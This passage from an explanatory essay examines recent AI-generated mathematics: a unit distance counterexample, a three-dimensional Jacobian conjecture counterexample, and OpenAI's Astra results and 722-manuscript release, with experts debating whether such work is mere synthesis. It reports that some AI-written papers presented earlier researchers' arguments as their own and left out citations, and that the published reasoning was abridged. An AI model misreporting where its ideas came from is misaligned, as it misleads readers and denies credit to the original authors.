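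Sawin explains why people who considered other number fields may have given up. The obvious generalisation is to choose one larger field and follow Erdős in using more and more of its primes. With any field, this gives the same leading term as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that larger fields help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

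### How the mathematicians judged the proof

Shankar gives the most generous verdict. He thinks the proof shows that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". He notes that the model spent most of its chain of thought on building a counterexample, though nearly all experts believed the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically.

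Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes that if somebody had brought together experts like the nine a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much work as the nine put into reading the model's proof. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. These experts would also have had a large advantage, because they would have known to look for a counterexample rather than a proof. According to Timothy Gowers, nobody intervened after giving the model the problem, so it had to decide for itself which to look for.

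Wood also points out that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She notes that the model's paper didn't properly cite the closely related earlier work. If a person had done this, readers would assume that they had thought of the ideas independently, but readers can't assume that about a model that has, in some sense, read all of that work.

Daniel Litt calls the solution "quite clever and natural" and says it's the first autonomous AI result that excites him for its own sake. He compares it to a few well-known problems that people solved with a short, clever argument. In his experience, such problems are rare, and most well-known open problems need new theory. He suspects that this one stayed open because people had settled on the wrong answer or didn't know the relevant number theory.

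Bloom was less impressed when he learned that the construction generalised Erdős's own. It showed that number theory is more useful for such problems than mathematicians had thought, but it didn't introduce powerful new geometric tools. He thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have done so. Tsimerman warns against calling the result obvious in hindsight. Whoever builds the construction has to decide how large the primes should be, how much of the grid to take and how much splitting to require, and these choices affect each other.

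The mathematicians mostly agree that experts already knew the proof's ingredients, that nobody had combined them for this purpose, and that combining them took skill. Shankar calls this originality, and many people would too if a person had written the proof. Gowers says that if the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had asked him about such a paper by a human author, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

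The model's working is harder to judge, because OpenAI has published only an abridged chain of thought. Alon and colleagues quote a passage about whether the huge degree of some constructions might be an advantage, followed by the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." That fits Shankar's account. But editing can remove failed attempts or make a lucky guess look planned. Even a complete chain of thought may include steps that don't affect the answer, as Zhao and colleagues found in open models.

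### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, short enough to fit in a social media post. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another by calculating each new coordinate with additions and multiplications. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is the factor by which the map changes the volume of a tiny region, with a minus sign if it also mirrors the region. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map doesn't merge any points very close to that one. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never merges any two points, and another polynomial map can reverse it.

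The Jacobian conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller generalised it in 1939, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Several well-known mathematicians published proofs that contained subtle errors.

The counterexample takes a point $(x, y, z)$ to a point with these three coordinates:

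$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see near the origin, where the other terms are negligible and the map is roughly $(z, y, 2x)$, which swaps two coordinates and doubles one. Checking it everywhere takes a longer but routine calculation.

The map also sends three different points to the same place. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ every term with an $x$ or $y$ vanishes, which leaves $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so the coordinates are

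$$\begin{aligned}
-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} &= -\tfrac14 \\
-\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} &= 0 \\
2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} &= 0
\end{aligned}$$

The third point is $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. Changing the signs of both $x$ and $y$ leaves the first output unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero here, so the result is again $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. A map that sends three points to the same output has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in every higher dimension, but it is still open in two.

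Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the map on 20 July. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that a friend brought up the problem and Alpöge gave it to the company's model Claude Fable 5 while watching the World Cup final. When Monash Lens covered the result that month, nobody had published his prompts or the model's output. So the public knows much less about how the model found this map than about how another model found the unit distance proof.

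Luck alone is a poor explanation for how the counterexample was found. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calculates that the determinant of a map of this kind could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which are zero in the counterexample. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, which gives 360 across the three coordinates. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

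A search would be easier if it started from a good guess about the map's form. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a few simple conditions determine which terms appear in an equivalent version of the map. One condition is a symmetry. Multiplying $x$ by any number and dividing $y$ by that number and $z$ by its square only rescales the outputs in a similar way. These conditions allow only 16 terms, so a search that started from them would have 16 coefficients to find. But the three researchers chose the conditions after seeing the map, and they still can't explain the values of the coefficients. According to Tao, others have since explained the map in geometric terms.

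Fable 5 may have guessed such a symmetry, found the map through a geometric idea, or tried many forms and checked each with software. This problem suits the guessing and checking that Kambhampati describes because a computer can check a candidate almost instantly. But without seeing the model's working, outsiders can't tell what made its guesses good.

### OpenAI's later results

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented more results, produced by an early version of its model Astra. Experts soon traced some key steps to earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof about packing spheres depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. Another proof shows that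 some groups (algebraic systems that describe symmetries) lack a property called soficity. Its main step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the step "creative and at the same time elementary".

These are the clearest cases of a model combining known ideas. They also show that a result can look more original to people outside a field than to those who know its recent papers. OpenAI first announced that no one had made progress on the problems for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

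On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

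Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checkable proof in Lean by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era.

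A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The source of the ideas is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

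The October release contains little information about how the model works. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the release includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results. It also doesn't provide a reliable success rate. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the rest could be failures or insignificant results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. This would also help show whether the proofs go beyond known methods, because the unsolved problems might share a feature, such as needing a method that no paper contains.

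On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any method for certain logic puzzles must be. The proof gives a faster method, so it may contain a new idea. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the proof, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they and their colleagues stress that their involvement doesn't certify the result.

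### What "only synthesis" predicts

If synthesising known solutions means picking out finished answers, it describes the ten Erdős problems of 2025 but not the later discoveries. An already published counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have been famous, since anyone could check it in minutes. Nine experts who knew the literature on both number theory and unit distances found earlier uses of the proof's ingredients but no earlier proof. Averaging old answers wouldn't produce these results either, because a small error in a coefficient of the counterexample or a step of the proof would make it invalid.

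If "synthesis" means composing known tools, the claim fits the unit distance proof and Astra's results about spheres and groups very well. It may also fit the Jacobian map, but nobody can say which tools the model used. But the claim also fits much of the mathematics people do. Wood remarks that applying ideas from one field to another often produces interesting and powerful results. Few people would deny that Ellenberg and Venkatesh were reasoning just because the pigeonhole principle was already well known.

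The claim that new proofs only combine known methods must be true at a fine enough scale, because each step of a formal proof applies a standard rule to axioms or earlier lines. The claim is informative only if somebody specifies how large the known pieces are and how hard it is to find the right way to join them.

Gowers proposes a way to measure that difficulty. He imagines giving experts hints until they can reconstruct a proof, and encoding the hints as briefly as possible in zeros and ones. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes $k$ bits and the experts then need time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

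$$2^k + t$$

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence. Ten bits correspond to about a thousand sequences, and forty bits to about a trillion.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is a single bit of information, though Gowers thinks it should count for more because it was so surprising. The next hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested adding a hint to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The whole sequence of hints seems fairly short to Gowers. He suspects that a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which solved most of another Erdős problem about distances, would have needed a much longer sequence because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

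He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured either sequence. The length of a sequence would also depend on which experts got the hints. But the idea turns "only synthesis" into a prediction that models will keep finding proofs with short hint sequences and missing those with long ones. Gowers wouldn't bet on that prediction. He expects models to soon solve many problems that people will find hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

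### What would count as more than combination

Litt's distinction between a clever argument and new theory suggests a stricter standard. A model would meet it by introducing a concept or method that experts can't trace to earlier work, and using it to prove something that existing methods couldn't. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians then used the method on other problems, as they did with the tools that Guth and Katz introduced.

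The unit distance proof meets the last part of this standard. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers that followed from it, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two others that disproves a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. The proof doesn't meet the first part, because its main tools were all in the literature. New theories also build on old concepts, so the standard will always have some borderline cases. Most published work by mathematicians wouldn't meet it.

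Choosing good questions might be another sign. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

A developer could also test a model's dependence on known tools directly, by training it without the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna or later work that uses their method, and then giving it the unit distance problem. If the model worked out the missing step, it would have done more than join published results. If it failed, that would show only that it needed the step, and an expert who had never read those papers might fail as well. Retraining a large model for one experiment would be very expensive.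 It would be cheaper to take a model whose training data ends before some new method appeared and give it problems that people solved only with that method.
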